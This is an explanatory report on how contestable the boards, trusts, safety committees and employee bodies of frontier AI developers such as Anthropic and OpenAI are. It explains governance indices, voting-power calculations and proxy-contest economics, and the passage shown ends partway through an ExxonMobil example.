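# How contestable are the boards, safety committees and employee bodies of frontier AI developers?

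## What are these bodies, and what makes a seat on them contestable?

A frontier AI developer is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google's parent company Alphabet, that trains AI models at or near the limit of what anyone can currently build. A small group of people holds formal authority over each company: the directors on its board and board committees and, at Anthropic and OpenAI, the members of a separate trust or foundation that chooses directors. Employees may also have their own bodies, such as a union or works council.

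People get these seats in different ways, and how a seat is filled largely determines whether anyone else could take it from its holder. A seat is contestable to the extent that someone the incumbents do not back could win election or appointment to it under the existing rules.

### The bodies and the routes to a seat

A board of directors hires and dismisses the chief executive, approves the largest decisions and owes legal duties to the company. Shareholders elect the directors, normally at an annual meeting. In practice, the board proposes one candidate for each seat. A shareholder who wants someone else has to nominate a rival and campaign for votes. This is called a proxy contest because most shareholders vote by proxy, without attending the meeting. If no rival stands, shareholders can only vote for the board's candidate or withhold their votes. Under the default rule in Delaware, the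 legal home of most large American companies, the candidate with the most votes wins, so an unopposed candidate needs only one vote. Many companies are stricter and require a director who doesn't win a majority to offer to resign.

Directors leave when their terms end, when they resign, or when shareholders vote to remove them. If a seat falls empty between meetings, the remaining directors can generally fill it. This is co-option, in which a body's existing members, or the executive it is meant to supervise, choose who fills its seats. Some companies have a staggered board, on which only about a third of the seats come up for election each year, so a challenger has to win at two annual meetings to gain a majority. Large American companies have mostly given up staggered boards this century, according to a Reuters report carried by the broadcaster KSL.

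Board committees handle part of the board's work, such as audit, executive pay or, at some AI developers, safety. The board, not shareholders, fills committee seats, usually from among its own members, so a person normally has to join the board first. Anthropic announced that its trust had appointed Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, to its board. He then became one of the two members of its safety and risk committee whom KSL named, and shareholders voted on neither appointment.

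The Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) is a body of trustees who elect and remove a majority of Anthropic's directors. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes five trustees with backgrounds in fields such as AI safety, national security and public policy. The trustees do not run the company, and NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains that they could dismiss the chief executive only through the directors they elect.

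The corresponding body at OpenAI is a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation. It appoints every director of OpenAI Group, the business, and can replace them at any time, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. But different parties can hold the powers to appoint and remove directors. Not For Private Gain, a campaign that followed OpenAI's restructuring, says the foundation's board has the sole right to hire the Group's directors but a non-exclusive right to fire them. If so, someone else could also remove a director, but only the foundation could appoint a replacement.

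Workers elect the people who hold seats on employee bodies. A union is an association that workers choose to join, often across many employers. Its members elect its officers, and it bargains over pay and conditions and can call a strike. A works council belongs to a single workplace or company, and the employees there elect it whether or not they belong to a union. Many European countries have works councils in some form, but American law has no equivalent.

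Germany's works councils are among the strongest. A small electoral board, typically of three employees, runs the election. Both employees and unions may nominate candidates, and the employer has no say over who stands. Once elected, the council has legal rights to information and consultation, and on some subjects the employer needs its consent. If they can't agree on one of those subjects, a conciliation committee can make a binding decision. German employees also elect members of the supervisory board, which appoints and oversees a company's managers. They elect a third of the board in companies with 500 to 2,000 employees, and almost half in larger ones.

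### Shares, votes and the public benefit corporation

In shareholder elections, the number of votes a shareholder has depends on the shares they hold. An ordinary share usually carries one vote, and some shares carry none. Supervoting shares carry more, often ten, and founders tend to keep them when they sell ordinary shares to the public. If a company has 100 shares, of which ten are the founder's supervoting shares with ten votes each and the rest are ordinary shares with one vote each, the founder has 100 votes and everyone else has 90 in total. The founder can then decide every election with a tenth of the equity. A person or group with enough votes to do this is called a controlling holder.

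Anthropic's seven co-founders jointly hold one share that has no economic value but carries 50.1% of the vote on general shareholder matters. Libnanews' *Anthropic* explains that the share's weight adjusts as the company issues new stock, so issuing more does not dilute its voting power. Buyers of ordinary shares cannot change the outcome of a director election "regardless of how they vote", according to the prospectus, as quoted in Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live*. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* contrasts this shared control with SpaceX, whose 2026 listing concentrated power in Elon Musk.

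Nasdaq's rules define a "controlled company" as one where a single person, group or other company holds more than half of the voting power for electing directors. Such a company need not have a majority of independent directors, or independent committees for pay and nominations. Anthropic qualifies because of the trust's power over its board, as KSL reported, and has used the exemption to put its president Daniela Amodei, the chief executive's sister, on the nominating committee. That committee recommends the board's own candidates, so an executive is helping to choose the people who will supervise the executives.

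Both Anthropic and OpenAI Group are also public benefit corporations (PBCs). Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the registration document for its share sale, states that a PBC's directors must balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and a stated public purpose. Anthropic's stated purpose is the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. Few listed companies are PBCs. Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* names the eyewear company Warby Parker, the insurer Lemonade and the software company Veeva Systems, all far smaller.

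The PBC form changes what directors must weigh but not who elects them. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), a post on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, therefore presents the trust as an addition to the basic form. The PBC form gives no vote to people the company harms, and under Delaware law only stockholders can sue to enforce the directors' balancing duty.

The PBC form may even make incumbent directors safer, because it gives them better legal grounds for turning down a takeover, which is one of the ways outsiders replace a board. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, told Boston 25 News that Twitter's directors could not have refused Musk's very high offer without breaching their duties, even if they had thought him the wrong owner. Directors of a PBC could have weighed other considerations.

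### Independence, accountability and turnover

A board can have other good qualities without being contestable, though discussions of AI governance often treat them as going together.

Independence means freedom from ties that could bias a member's judgment. Anthropic's trustees hold no equity in the company and are independent of its management and investors, as Anthropic (2026) emphasised when the trust appointed Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the US Federal Reserve, as a trustee in July. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), quotes the company's statement that the trustees elect future trustees, so a well-qualified critic whom the sitting trustees did not want would have no published route to a seat. Independence can make seats less contestable here, because rules that stop investors from influencing the trustees also stop investors from replacing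 them. Contestable seats also often go to people who are not independent, such as the nominee of a hedge fund that has just won a proxy contest.

Accountability means having to answer for one's conduct to someone who can impose consequences. A charity's directors answer to state attorneys general, and OpenAI completed its 2025 restructuring only after nearly a year of talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. An attorney general's power to take directors to court is a serious check, but it doesn't allow a rival candidate to stand against them.

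Turnover is how often the members change, and members can change without any contest. OpenAI's foundation had eight directors when the company restructured. Three more have since joined by appointment, according to the OpenAI Foundation: Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment, and David Vélez and Robin Vince, the heads of the banks Nubank and BNY. At Anthropic, the director Jay Kreps resigned in May 2026, and loops found the seat still empty in early October. The trust had the right to fill it, so no outsider could have campaigned for it in the meantime. Conversely, a director may hold a fully contestable seat for twenty years because shareholders are content.

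"Contested" is a narrower term than "contestable". A seat is contested when more candidates stand than there are places, which anyone can check by counting. Whether a seat is contestable depends on the rules and the distribution of power, so it has to be inferred.

### Where the idea comes from

The economist William Baumol popularised the term "contestable" in 1982 with his theory of contestable markets. He argued that even a lone firm may charge competitive prices if others could easily enter its market, whereas economists had tended to judge competition by the number of firms. In the ideal case, entry and exit are free, newcomers have access to the same technology, and they incur no sunk costs, meaning costs they could not recover on leaving. If the incumbent raised its price, a rival could enter, undercut it, take the profit and leave. This threat keeps the incumbent's price down even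 if no rival enters.

Henry Manne had already made a similar argument about companies in 1965, that the threat of a takeover disciplines managers because letting the share price fall invites one. By the same reasoning, a board director who has never faced an opponent may still behave as if one could appear.

The theory's conditions fit boardrooms badly, though. A challenger who loses a proxy contest does not get the campaign money back, while incumbents normally spend the company's money on their own campaigns. Incumbents also write many of the nomination rules. A long record without contests may therefore mean either that the threat of a challenge restrains incumbents or that there is no threat.

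In *Polyarchy* (1971), the political scientist Robert Dahl separated two dimensions of democracy: how far opponents may openly compete for power, and how many people may take part. The distinction is also useful for companies. A shareholder election can be open to any investor with enough votes but closed to employees and the public. A works council election includes the whole workforce, but the winners gain only limited powers.

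Adam Przeworski wrote more bluntly in 1991 that democracy is a system in which parties lose elections. In later work, he and his colleagues required that the outcome be uncertain beforehand, that the winner take office, and that the contest recur. They also declined to classify a country as a democracy if its rulers had never lost, since no one could tell whether those rulers would have left. This rule excluded Botswana, where elections looked fair but the same party had won every one since independence in 1966. When that party lost in 2024, it handed over power, so the rule had probably been too strict in Botswana's case for decades. An observed defeat is the strongest evidence that incumbents can lose, but they may be able to lose even if they never have.

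### Who can replace the appointers?

An elected seat is contestable if a challenger could win the vote, but replacing the holder of an appointed seat depends on persuading or replacing whoever makes the appointment.

Narasimhan's place on Anthropic's safety and risk committee depends on the board, and his place on the board depends on the trustees. If the trustees choose their own successors and nobody else can intervene, outsiders have no way to influence any of these appointments. Whether anybody can intervene depends on the documents and how people read them. Before the listing, loops found nothing in Anthropic's certificate of incorporation that let other shareholders override the trust, and supposed that any such provision was in the unpublished trust agreement. Three weeks later, the AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026) concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and the employees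 can overrule the trust together. If so, the trustees can be replaced, but by insiders whom the trust is supposed to check.

At OpenAI, the foundation appoints the Group's directors. A nonprofit like the foundation has no shareholders, and if it also has no voting members, as is common in the United States, its sitting directors elect new directors.

At a conventional listed company, the chain of accountability ends with the shareholders. If one of them has a controlling stake, it ends with that person, whose power comes from owning shares that no election can take away. A works council has the shortest chain, because the employees who elect it can vote it out.

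### The companies

OpenAI, Anthropic, Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, all build frontier models. Microsoft and Amazon also develop models and matter as investors. OpenAI says Microsoft held roughly 27% of OpenAI Group after the 2025 restructuring. Amazon and Google each held a stake in Anthropic worth more than $100 billion at its offer price, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026).

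SpaceX listed its shares in June 2026 and Anthropic on 19 November, while OpenAI does not plan to list before 2027, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic began trading after biggest IPO*. Listed companies regularly disclose information about directors and shareholder votes, so the evidence on OpenAI is different in kind. The French developer Mistral and the Chinese developers are useful comparisons because they operate under other company and labour laws. American proxy disclosure rules do not apply to them, and less information about them is public.

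| Company | Body | Who fills its seats |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | Board of OpenAI Group | OpenAI Foundation |
| OpenAI | Board of the OpenAI Foundation | Appointment, with no shareholder vote |
| OpenAI | Safety and Security Committee | Board of the OpenAI Foundation |
| Anthropic | Board of directors, four of seven seats | Long-Term Benefit Trust |
| Anthropic | Board of directors, other three seats | Shareholders, with 50.1% of the vote held by the co-founders |
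| Anthropic | Long-Term Benefit Trust | Sitting trustees |
| Anthropic | Safety and risk committee | Board of directors |
| Alphabet, Meta, SpaceX, Microsoft, Amazon | Board of directors | Shareholders |

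## How can contestability be measured?

Knowing who holds a seat is not enough to tell how hard it would be for someone else to take it. Researchers have tried to measure this by counting the rules that obstruct challengers, working out who has the votes, and looking at past elections. Any of these methods can give a badly wrong answer on its own, as the example of a hypothetical company shows.

Dunmore AI's shareholders elect all seven of its directors every year. The founder, who has been chief executive from the start, holds 51% of the votes, and two investment funds, North and South, hold 29% and 20%. The founder's shares carry ten votes each and the funds' shares carry one, so the founder has a majority of the votes with only about 9.4% of the capital.

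### Counting the rules

Gompers, Ishii and Metrick (2003), in *Corporate Governance and Equity Prices*, treated corporations as republics whose voters are the shareholders. They recorded 24 governance provisions at about 1,500 large American companies in the 1990s, and gave a company one point for each provision that shifted power from shareholders to managers:

G = x₁ + x₂ + … + x₂₄

Each x is 1 if the company's position on that provision weakens its shareholders, and 0 otherwise. A company usually gets a point for having a defence, such as a staggered board, but for two provisions it gets a point for lacking a protection. One is the secret ballot, which stops managers from seeing how each shareholder voted. The other is cumulative voting, which lets shareholders cast all their votes for one candidate, so that a large minority holder can win a seat. Gompers and colleagues called companies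 with five points or fewer "democracies" and those with 14 or more "dictatorships".

Bebchuk, Cohen and Ferrell (2009), in *What Matters in Corporate Governance?*, suspected that most of the 24 provisions were noise. They kept the six that shareholders themselves most often voted against. In 2003 and 2004, for example, 91% of non-binding shareholder resolutions against staggered boards passed. Their entrenchment index, or E-index, is the number of these six provisions that a company has, from zero to six:

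- a staggered board
- limits on shareholders' power to amend the bylaws
- a supermajority requirement for mergers
- a supermajority requirement for amending the charter
- a poison pill, which in practice stops a hostile bidder from buying more than a set share of the company, usually 10–15%
- golden parachutes, which are large payments to executives who lose their jobs after a change of control

A staggered board most directly affects contests for seats, because it delays any change of majority. A poison pill leaves everyone free to vote but stops a challenger from buying the votes. Because boards can adopt a pill at short notice without asking shareholders, a company without one still has a "shadow pill", and a low score can make it look more open than it is.

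These indices became well known because they seemed to predict share returns. Gompers and colleagues' "democracies" beat their "dictatorships" by 8.5% a year in the 1990s. *Learning and the Disappearing Association between Governance and Returns* (Bebchuk, Cohen and Wang, 2013) found that the correlation did not persist in 2000–2008. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *What Matters in Governance?* (2017) goes further and disputes that good governance means stronger shareholder rights.

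Errors in the data are a more serious problem for measuring contestability. An index that fails to predict share prices can still be a fair count of obstacles, but only if its entries are right. In *Cleaning Corporate Governance*, Frankenreiter, Hwang and colleagues (2022) checked the G-index against three decades of corporate charters and found an error rate above 80%. Entries on whether shareholders could call a special meeting were wrong 64% of the time, those on staggered boards 17%, and those on whether a company had two classes of shares about 5%. Correcting the data shrank the gap in returns between "democracies" and "dictatorships" by 17% to 30%, depending on the sample.

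Dunmore has none of the six provisions, so its E-index is zero, the best possible score, even though its founder decides every election. Bebchuk and colleagues left out companies with two classes of shares because supervoting shares may protect incumbents so well that other defences hardly matter. Gompers and colleagues also left them out, because they considered the voting arrangements too varied to compare. Such companies made up less than a tenth of the 1990s sample. Among today's AI developers, the same exclusion would remove Alphabet and Meta.

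A simple subtraction captures some of what the indices miss. If v is a holder's share of the votes and c is the same holder's share of the capital, the gap between them is:

gap = v − c

For Dunmore's founder, the gap is 51 − 9.4, or 41.6 percentage points. Some analysts divide v by c instead, but that is impossible when c is zero, as it is for the share Anthropic's co-founders hold jointly, which has no economic value. That share alone has a gap of 50.1 points.

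The gap between a holder's share of votes and share of capital shows how little the holder stands to lose financially from a bad decision, but not whether the holder is in control. Someone with 51% of both has a gap of zero and can still appoint the whole board.

### Working out who has the votes

Votes translate into power unevenly. The Banzhaf index, named after the lawyer John Banzhaf, measures how often a shareholder's votes make the difference between winning and losing. To compute it, one lists every possible coalition of shareholders and marks those with a majority. A shareholder is critical to a winning coalition if it would lose its majority without them. If βᵢ is the number of coalitions to which shareholder i is critical, that shareholder's power is:

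powerᵢ = βᵢ ÷ (β₁ + β₂ + … + βₙ)

Dunmore has three shareholders and so seven possible coalitions.

| Coalition | Votes | Majority? | Critical members |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Founder | 51% | Yes | Founder |
| North | 29% | No | None |
| South | 20% | No | None |
| Founder and North | 80% | Yes | Founder |
| Founder and South | 71% | Yes | Founder |
| North and South | 49% | No | None |
| All three | 100% | Yes | Founder |

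The founder is critical four times and the funds never are, so the founder's power is 4/4, or 100%, and each fund's is 0/4. Together the funds hold 49% of the votes and about 91% of the capital, but they have no power over who sits on the board.

Now suppose the founder sells a few shares, so that the founder has 49% of the votes, North has 30% and South has 21%. Any two of them can now form a majority, but none can alone. Each is critical in two coalitions, so each has a third of the power. The founder's loss of two percentage points has raised the funds' combined share of power from zero to two thirds. When one holder has about half the votes, small differences in shareholdings matter far more than a long list of bylaws.

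Shareholders with very different stakes can also have equal power. *De Facto Control*, a 2017 paper on the law of corporate nationality, gives the example of three stockholders with 50, 49 and 1 shares, where a decision needs 51. Under the Banzhaf index, the largest has 60% of the power and the other two have 20% each, because the largest can reach 51 with either of them. The main alternative, the Shapley–Shubik index, counts how often each holder tips a coalition into a majority, across every order in which the holders could join. For the same company it gives about 67%, 17% and 17%. *Power and Control in Complex Networks* (2026) attributes such differences to the Banzhaf index ignoring the order of joining and giving every coalition equal weight.

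The calculation also shows that the same rule can entrench managers at one company and protect minority shareholders at another. Suppose Dunmore adopted a rule that charter amendments need two thirds of the votes. Its E-index would rise from zero to one, which is intended to indicate more entrenchment. But the founder could no longer amend the charter without the support of at least one of the funds. Each fund's power over amendments would rise from zero to 20%, while its power in director elections would not change.

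Power indices have never been widely used in corporate finance. *Backbone of complex networks of corporations* (2009) attributes this to computational and conceptual problems and to inconsistencies, and *α-Indirect Control in Onion-like Networks* (2021) adds that the indices work poorly for companies that own shares in each other. Power indices also treat every coalition of shareholders as possible, although a pension fund and a founder's family may never vote together.

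Power indices are most reliable for identifying shareholders who have votes but no power. Similarly, *The Origin of Corporate Control Power* (2021) calculates the Shapley–Shubik index for director elections and counts the companies where the largest shareholder's index is 1, which means the other shareholders have no power.

A simpler measure is the smallest group that could replace a majority of the board:

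k = the fewest holders whose votes add up to more than half of those cast

The share of votes a group needs depends on turnout. If holders of only 80% of the votes take part, more than 40% of all votes is enough. With a staggered board, the group also has to vote together at two annual meetings.

At Dunmore, k = 1 because the founder alone can replace the majority of the board, and no group that excludes the founder can do so, whatever its size. A low k can therefore mean either that a board is very easy to replace or that one person controls the outcome. Checking who belongs to the group distinguishes the two cases.

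For an appointed board, the count should be of the people who appoint the directors. Suppose Dunmore's charter let a trust of five people choose four of the seven directors by majority vote. Three trustees could then replace most of the board, which the founder and both funds could not do even by voting together. A Banzhaf calculation based on the share register would still assign the founder total power.

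### Looking at what happened

Election records have the advantage that they describe events. The most basic figure is the share of seats contested:

share contested = contested seats ÷ seats up for election

When one rival runs against a slate of seven for seven seats, it makes sense to count one seat as contested, because only one member of the slate can lose.

The margin of victory shows how close the challenger came:

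margin = (votes for the lowest-placed winner − votes for the highest-placed loser) ÷ votes cast

A director who runs unopposed has no margin of victory. If the director gets 60% support, the other 40% withheld their votes rather than backing a rival, so the result is not a narrow win.

Another measure, which the political scientists Markku Laakso and Rein Taagepera proposed in 1979 for counting parties, is the effective number of candidates. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the candidates' shares of the vote, then:

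N = 1 ÷ (p₁² + p₂² + …)

The effective number of candidates, N, is 1 when a candidate is unopposed and 2 when two candidates split the vote evenly. If one wins by 90% to 10%, N is about 1.2, so a token opponent raises it only slightly.

Suppose that after ten quiet years North and South nominate a rival for one seat at Dunmore. The founder votes for the incumbent and the funds vote for the rival, so the incumbent wins by 51% to 49%. The margin is two points and N is 2.0 to one decimal place. By these figures the election was about as close as a two-way race can be, although the founder knew the result before anybody voted. Analysts can subtract a controlling holder's votes to see what everyone else wanted, but this doesn't change who holds the seat.

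The incumbent re-election rate has a different weakness:

re-election rate = incumbents who win ÷ incumbents who stand

Re-election rates can understate contestability because incumbents who expect to lose tend to resign first. Suppose ten directors' terms are ending. Two hear that large shareholders intend to vote them out and resign, citing other commitments, and the other eight stand and win. The re-election rate is 100%, even though shareholders have in effect removed two directors. Dividing by all ten gives 80%, which is closer to the truth, but this method also treats directors who wanted to retire as if they had been forced out.

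To correct for this properly, one would have to know why each person left:

forced share = forced departures ÷ all departures

Companies rarely disclose whether a director was forced out. Chief executives' dismissals are also often reported as voluntary, so *Co-opted Boards* (Coles, Daniel and Naveen, 2014) classes a departure as forced, as an approximation, if the chief executive was under 60. This rule counts a 45-year-old who leaves for a better job as dismissed. Age is an even weaker clue for outside directors, who serve part-time and may leave because of a conflict of interest. If four directors have left Dunmore and the founder had privately told two of them that they would not be renominated, half the departures were forced, although the published share is zero.

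### The co-opted share of a board

The main contribution of Coles and colleagues was a measure of the chief executive's hold over the board:

co-option = directors appointed after the chief executive took office ÷ board size

One measure is the share of directors who joined the board after the current chief executive took office. The reasoning is that chief executives influence who joins while they are in charge, and shareholders almost always elect the slate that management proposes, so these directors may feel some loyalty in return. The share averaged 0.47 in a sample of large, medium-sized and small listed American companies from 1996 to 2010. A second version weights directors by how long they have served, on the view that loyalty and influence both grow with time.

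Boards with more co-opted directors were less likely to dismiss a chief executive for poor results. An increase of one standard deviation in co-option weakened the link between performance and dismissal by about two thirds. Co-opted directors who met the usual definition of independence behaved much like directors who weren't independent.

This correlation could arise because successful chief executives get both friendlier boards and longer careers. The results largely held when Coles and colleagues addressed this by using a 2002 change in stock exchange rules, which required some companies to add independent directors and so raised their share of co-opted directors for reasons unrelated to performance.

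Later work has linked co-option to takeover defences, and CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How Co-Opted Boards Lead to Anti-Takeover Provisions* (2025) reports that the number of co-opted directors has risen since 2002. *The bright side of co‐opted boards*, however, links them to more innovation, because managers who feel secure in their jobs can take more risks.

At Dunmore, every director except the founder joined after the founder became chief executive, so co-option is 6/7, or 0.86. If the founder has served ten years and the other six directors five years each, tenure-weighted co-option is 30/40, or 0.75.

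Any company whose founder still runs it will score high on co-option, because the founder arrived before the other directors. Coles and colleagues allowed for long tenures by also testing the part of co-option that the chief executive's time in office does not explain. But the measure can still fail to show who controls the board. If Dunmore's founder hired a new chief executive from outside and stayed on as a director, co-option would fall to zero that day, even though the founder would still choose the whole board.

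The formula also depends only on dates, so it counts a director as co-opted even if they joined last year by defeating the chief executive's candidate in a proxy contest. Coles and colleagues acknowledge that chief executives have much less influence in such cases, which are few. These cases are the most interesting ones for a study of contestability, so it is worth checking by hand who nominated each director.

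### When nobody stands

Most company boards have no contests on record. The record would look the same whether shareholders are satisfied with the directors, the threat of a challenge is keeping the directors in line (as in Baumol's theory), or shareholders have concluded that a challenge is hopeless.

The best way to start telling them apart is to look at voting power. Before the funds' attempt at Dunmore, the threat of a challenge could not have disciplined anyone, because no challenger could have won. The funds might have been content or resigned, and the election record could not show which. If the founder had held only 30% of the votes, the threat of a challenge would have been a plausible explanation. An analyst could then look for signs of pressure, such as withheld votes, open letters from investors, or a settlement in which the board gives a challenger a seat to avoid an election.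 Settlements are easy to miss because the share of seats contested stays at zero even though a challenger gains a seat.

A company's size can protect its directors even when its rules do not. Bebchuk and colleagues noted that, of the 15 companies in their data worth more than $100 billion in 2002, only one had more than three of the six entrenching provisions. Nobody had then launched a hostile bid or proxy fight against a company that large, so their managers had little need of defences. The lack of challenges, despite low E-index scores, was more likely because few challengers could afford to try than because shareholders were content. Companies that large have since been challenged, as in 2021, when Engine No. 1, a small hedge fund, won three seats on ExxonMobil's board.

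Small numbers are a further problem. If each election has a probability p of being contested, and elections are independent, the chance of seeing no contests in n elections is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest value of p that is still reasonably compatible with an empty record, at the usual 95% confidence level, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 ÷ n

If none of n independent elections is contested, the 95% upper confidence bound on the rate of contested elections is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 60 such elections, the bound is about 5%, so the record is still consistent with one election in twenty attracting a challenger.

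Elections at one company are far from independent. Dunmore held 70 elections for individual seats in its first ten years, and if they were independent, the upper bound would be about 4%. But they took place at only ten meetings, where the same shareholders voted on all seven seats at once. A standard correction for grouped data divides the number of observations by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the size of each group and ρ measures how alike its members are. Here m = 7 and ρ = 1, because the seats at each meeting always go the same way, so the 70 elections count as ten independent observations and the upper bound rises to about 26%. Even ten is an overestimate, since the founder held the same 51% at every meeting.

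Pooling many companies gives a larger sample but mixes companies that have a controlling shareholder with companies that don't. Anthropic listed so recently that it has no elections as a public company to count.

Besides, the rule of three only limits how often contests occur. It gives no information about whether a challenger would win one.

### Five measures for comparing AI developers

None of the measures above works equally well for an elected board, a trust that appoints directors and a works council. This report therefore compares these bodies using the five measures below, which are its own and which nobody has validated as an index. They cover rules (who may nominate), power (who decides, and the smallest group able to replace a majority) and outcomes (contests observed, and how departures came about).

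| Measure | Where to find the answer | Answer for Dunmore |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who may nominate | Bylaws, trust agreement or election law | Any shareholder |
| Who decides | Charter and list of large shareholders, or the rules of the appointing body | The founder |
| Smallest group able to replace a majority | Calculation from voting power, removal rights and length of terms | One person, the founder; no group without the founder |
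| Contests observed | Candidate lists and published vote counts | One seat in 11 annual elections; the challenger lost |
| How departures came about | Company announcements, regulatory filings and press reports | Four resignations, with no reason given |

For listed American companies, most of this information is public. The annual proxy statement, which a company sends to shareholders before they vote, lists its directors and anyone who owns more than 5% of a class of voting shares. Within four business days of the shareholder meeting, the company must publish the vote count for each director. It must also report resignations, and if a director left because of a disagreement over the company's operations, policies or practices, it must describe the disagreement. If a director resigns without giving a reason, researchers will find little evidence of why.

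Private companies and nonprofits publish less than listed companies. An American charity's annual tax return lists its directors but does not show how the board voted on them. Trust agreements can stay private. If the document setting out a nomination or removal right is unpublished, the holder of that right should be recorded as "unknown", not "nobody". For unions and works councils, the law or the union's own rules usually specify who may nominate and vote, but the election results are harder to find.

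The five answers should not be added into a single score. Dunmore would earn points for its open nominations and annual elections, and those points would offset the one fact that makes both useless to a challenger. Bebchuk and colleagues made a related complaint about commercial governance ratings, one of which used 61 elements and another more than 600. They argued that counting many unimportant provisions dilutes the few that matter and encourages companies to improve their ranking through irrelevant changes.

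### What the AI company scorecards cover

Several organisations grade AI developers, but mostly on things other than contestability. SaferAI, a French nonprofit, rates companies' published plans for managing risk, including who is responsible for each risk and whether anyone independent oversees it. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, from researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores what companies disclose about their models. Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) describes the index's criteria as covering the inputs to training, the model's characteristics and its later use. These criteria don't cover what a company discloses about its board.

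The closest match is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology. The index's fourth edition, published in July, grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. Three of the four indicators in the governance and accountability area concern whistleblowing. The other, "company structure and mandate", covers whether a company's legal form, ownership and duties let it put safety ahead of short-term profit.

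For Anthropic, that indicator partly covers two of the five measures. According to the entry, existing trustees select new ones in consultation with the company, and large enough supermajorities of stockholders could change the arrangement. OpenAI's entry covers the foundation's control of the business but not who could replace the foundation's directors. The entries for Meta, DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral each read only "For-profit company", so Meta's omits Mark Zuckerberg's control of its shareholder votes.

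None of the four indicators counts contested seats. The Future of Life Institute collects evidence on departures linked to safety governance, but it uses this evidence to judge whether employees feel able to raise concerns, not to establish how directors lose their seats. The structure indicator may even reward a lack of contestability. It measures whether binding mechanisms constrain shareholders and managers, and a trust whose members nobody outside can remove would fit that description well.

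The grades don't separate these things either. Anthropic received a B for governance and accountability, OpenAI a C and Meta a D+, but expert reviewers graded the area as a whole and chose their own weights, so a good whistleblowing policy could make up for a closed board. The evidence also stops at 3 June 2026, months before Anthropic's prospectus set out the co-founders' 50.1% vote.

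## What happens when corporate board seats are contested?

Contests for board seats are rare at ordinary American companies. *The Myth of the Shareholder Franchise* (Bebchuk, 2007) used company filings to classify the 303 cases from 1996 to 2005 in which someone filed a proxy statement to campaign against a company's board. Of these, 74 were not about electing directors, 88 were mainly attempts to bring about a takeover or sale, and 23 concerned the structure of investment funds. In the remaining 118, about 12 a year among several thousand listed companies, a rival team wanted to run the company differently.

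| Company's market value | Challenges, 1996–2005 | Challenger won | Success rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Up to $50 million | 61 | 23 | 38% |
| $50–100 million | 20 | 8 | 40% |
| $100–200 million | 13 | 6 | 46% |
| Over $200 million | 24 | 8 | 33% |
| All | 118 | 45 | 38% |

At companies worth more than $200 million, challengers won less than once a year. The count leaves out challengers who settled with the board before filing anything.

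Bebchuk doubted that shareholders were simply content. Hundreds of companies had restated their earnings in those years, and many boards had ignored resolutions that a majority of shareholders supported. Martin Lipton, the lawyer who invented the poison pill, disagreed. In *The Many Myths of Lucian Bebchuk*, Lipton and Savitt (2007) accused Bebchuk of ignoring how boards behave and of designing reforms to encourage costly contests.

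### The challenger's calculation

Cost can keep challengers away even when shareholders would gain a great deal from a contest. Suppose that a shareholder owns a share s of the company, that a successful contest would add V to the company's value, and that the chance of success is p. The contest costs the challenger C. It pays for the challenger only if:

p × s × V > C

If a shareholder with 1% of a company could spend $5 million on a board contest that had a 40% chance of adding $500 million to the company's value, the shareholder's expected gain would be 0.4 × 0.01 × $500 million, or $2 million. That is less than the contest would cost, so the shareholder stays out, even though all the shareholders together could have expected to gain $200 million. This is a free-rider problem because the other shareholders would get 99% of the benefit without paying any of the cost.

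With these figures, a challenger needs at least 2.5% of the company to break even. A challenger who wins control can often get the company to reimburse the campaign. This reduces the expected cost to 0.6 × $5 million, or $3 million, and the break-even holding to 1.5%, so the 1% holder would still not run a campaign.

Bebchuk's own example also allows for the incumbents' spending. A holder of 3% of a $200 million company considers a contest that would cost it $500,000, with an even chance of winning. A win would raise the company's value by 5%, and a defeat would still raise it by 2% because the contest would have frightened the directors. The incumbents would spend 1% of the company's value defending themselves, so shareholders as a group would gain 2.5% on average, or $5 million. The challenger's share of that gain would be $150,000, which is less than its expected campaign costs of $250,000,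 assuming it is reimbursed if it wins.

Real campaigns vary widely in cost. Challengers budgeted about $1.8 million on average for the 2025 season and companies about $4.6 million, according to *Counting the cost of a proxy fight* (Booth, 2025). At $1.8 million, a campaign would barely be worthwhile for the 1% holder in the first example. But challengers who won at least one seat spent nearly $5 million on average, about three times as much as those who won none. The money may have helped them win, or they may have spent more because they had a good chance. *The Costs of Shareholder Activism* (Gantchev, 2010) modelled the whole campaign, including the earlier negotiations, and estimated that a campaign ending in a proxy fight costs $10.71 million on average.

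Challengers also have to persuade shareholders that they would do better than the incumbents, and Bebchuk points out that starting a contest doesn't prove they would. A challenger may be overconfident, or may want control for its own benefit. It may also be unable to name its choice of chief executive, because a candidate who is running another company won't want their candidacy made public. Fund managers who hope to win business from companies also have a reason not to annoy those companies' boards.

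In *Picking Friends Before Picking (Proxy) Fights*, Brav and colleagues studied how mutual funds vote in contests and found that challengers are more likely to start a contest, and to take it to a vote, where they expect shareholders to be sympathetic. A challenger's chance of success at a company picked at random is therefore probably lower than 38%.

### Engine No. 1 at ExxonMobil

A very small shareholder can still win a board contest. When the hedge fund Engine No. 1 announced its campaign at ExxonMobil in December 2020, it held about 0.02% of the company, worth roughly $40 million, and expected to spend about $30 million on the campaign. To recover that through its shares, the campaign's expected benefit to ExxonMobil would have had to be $150 billion, more than half of what the company was worth.

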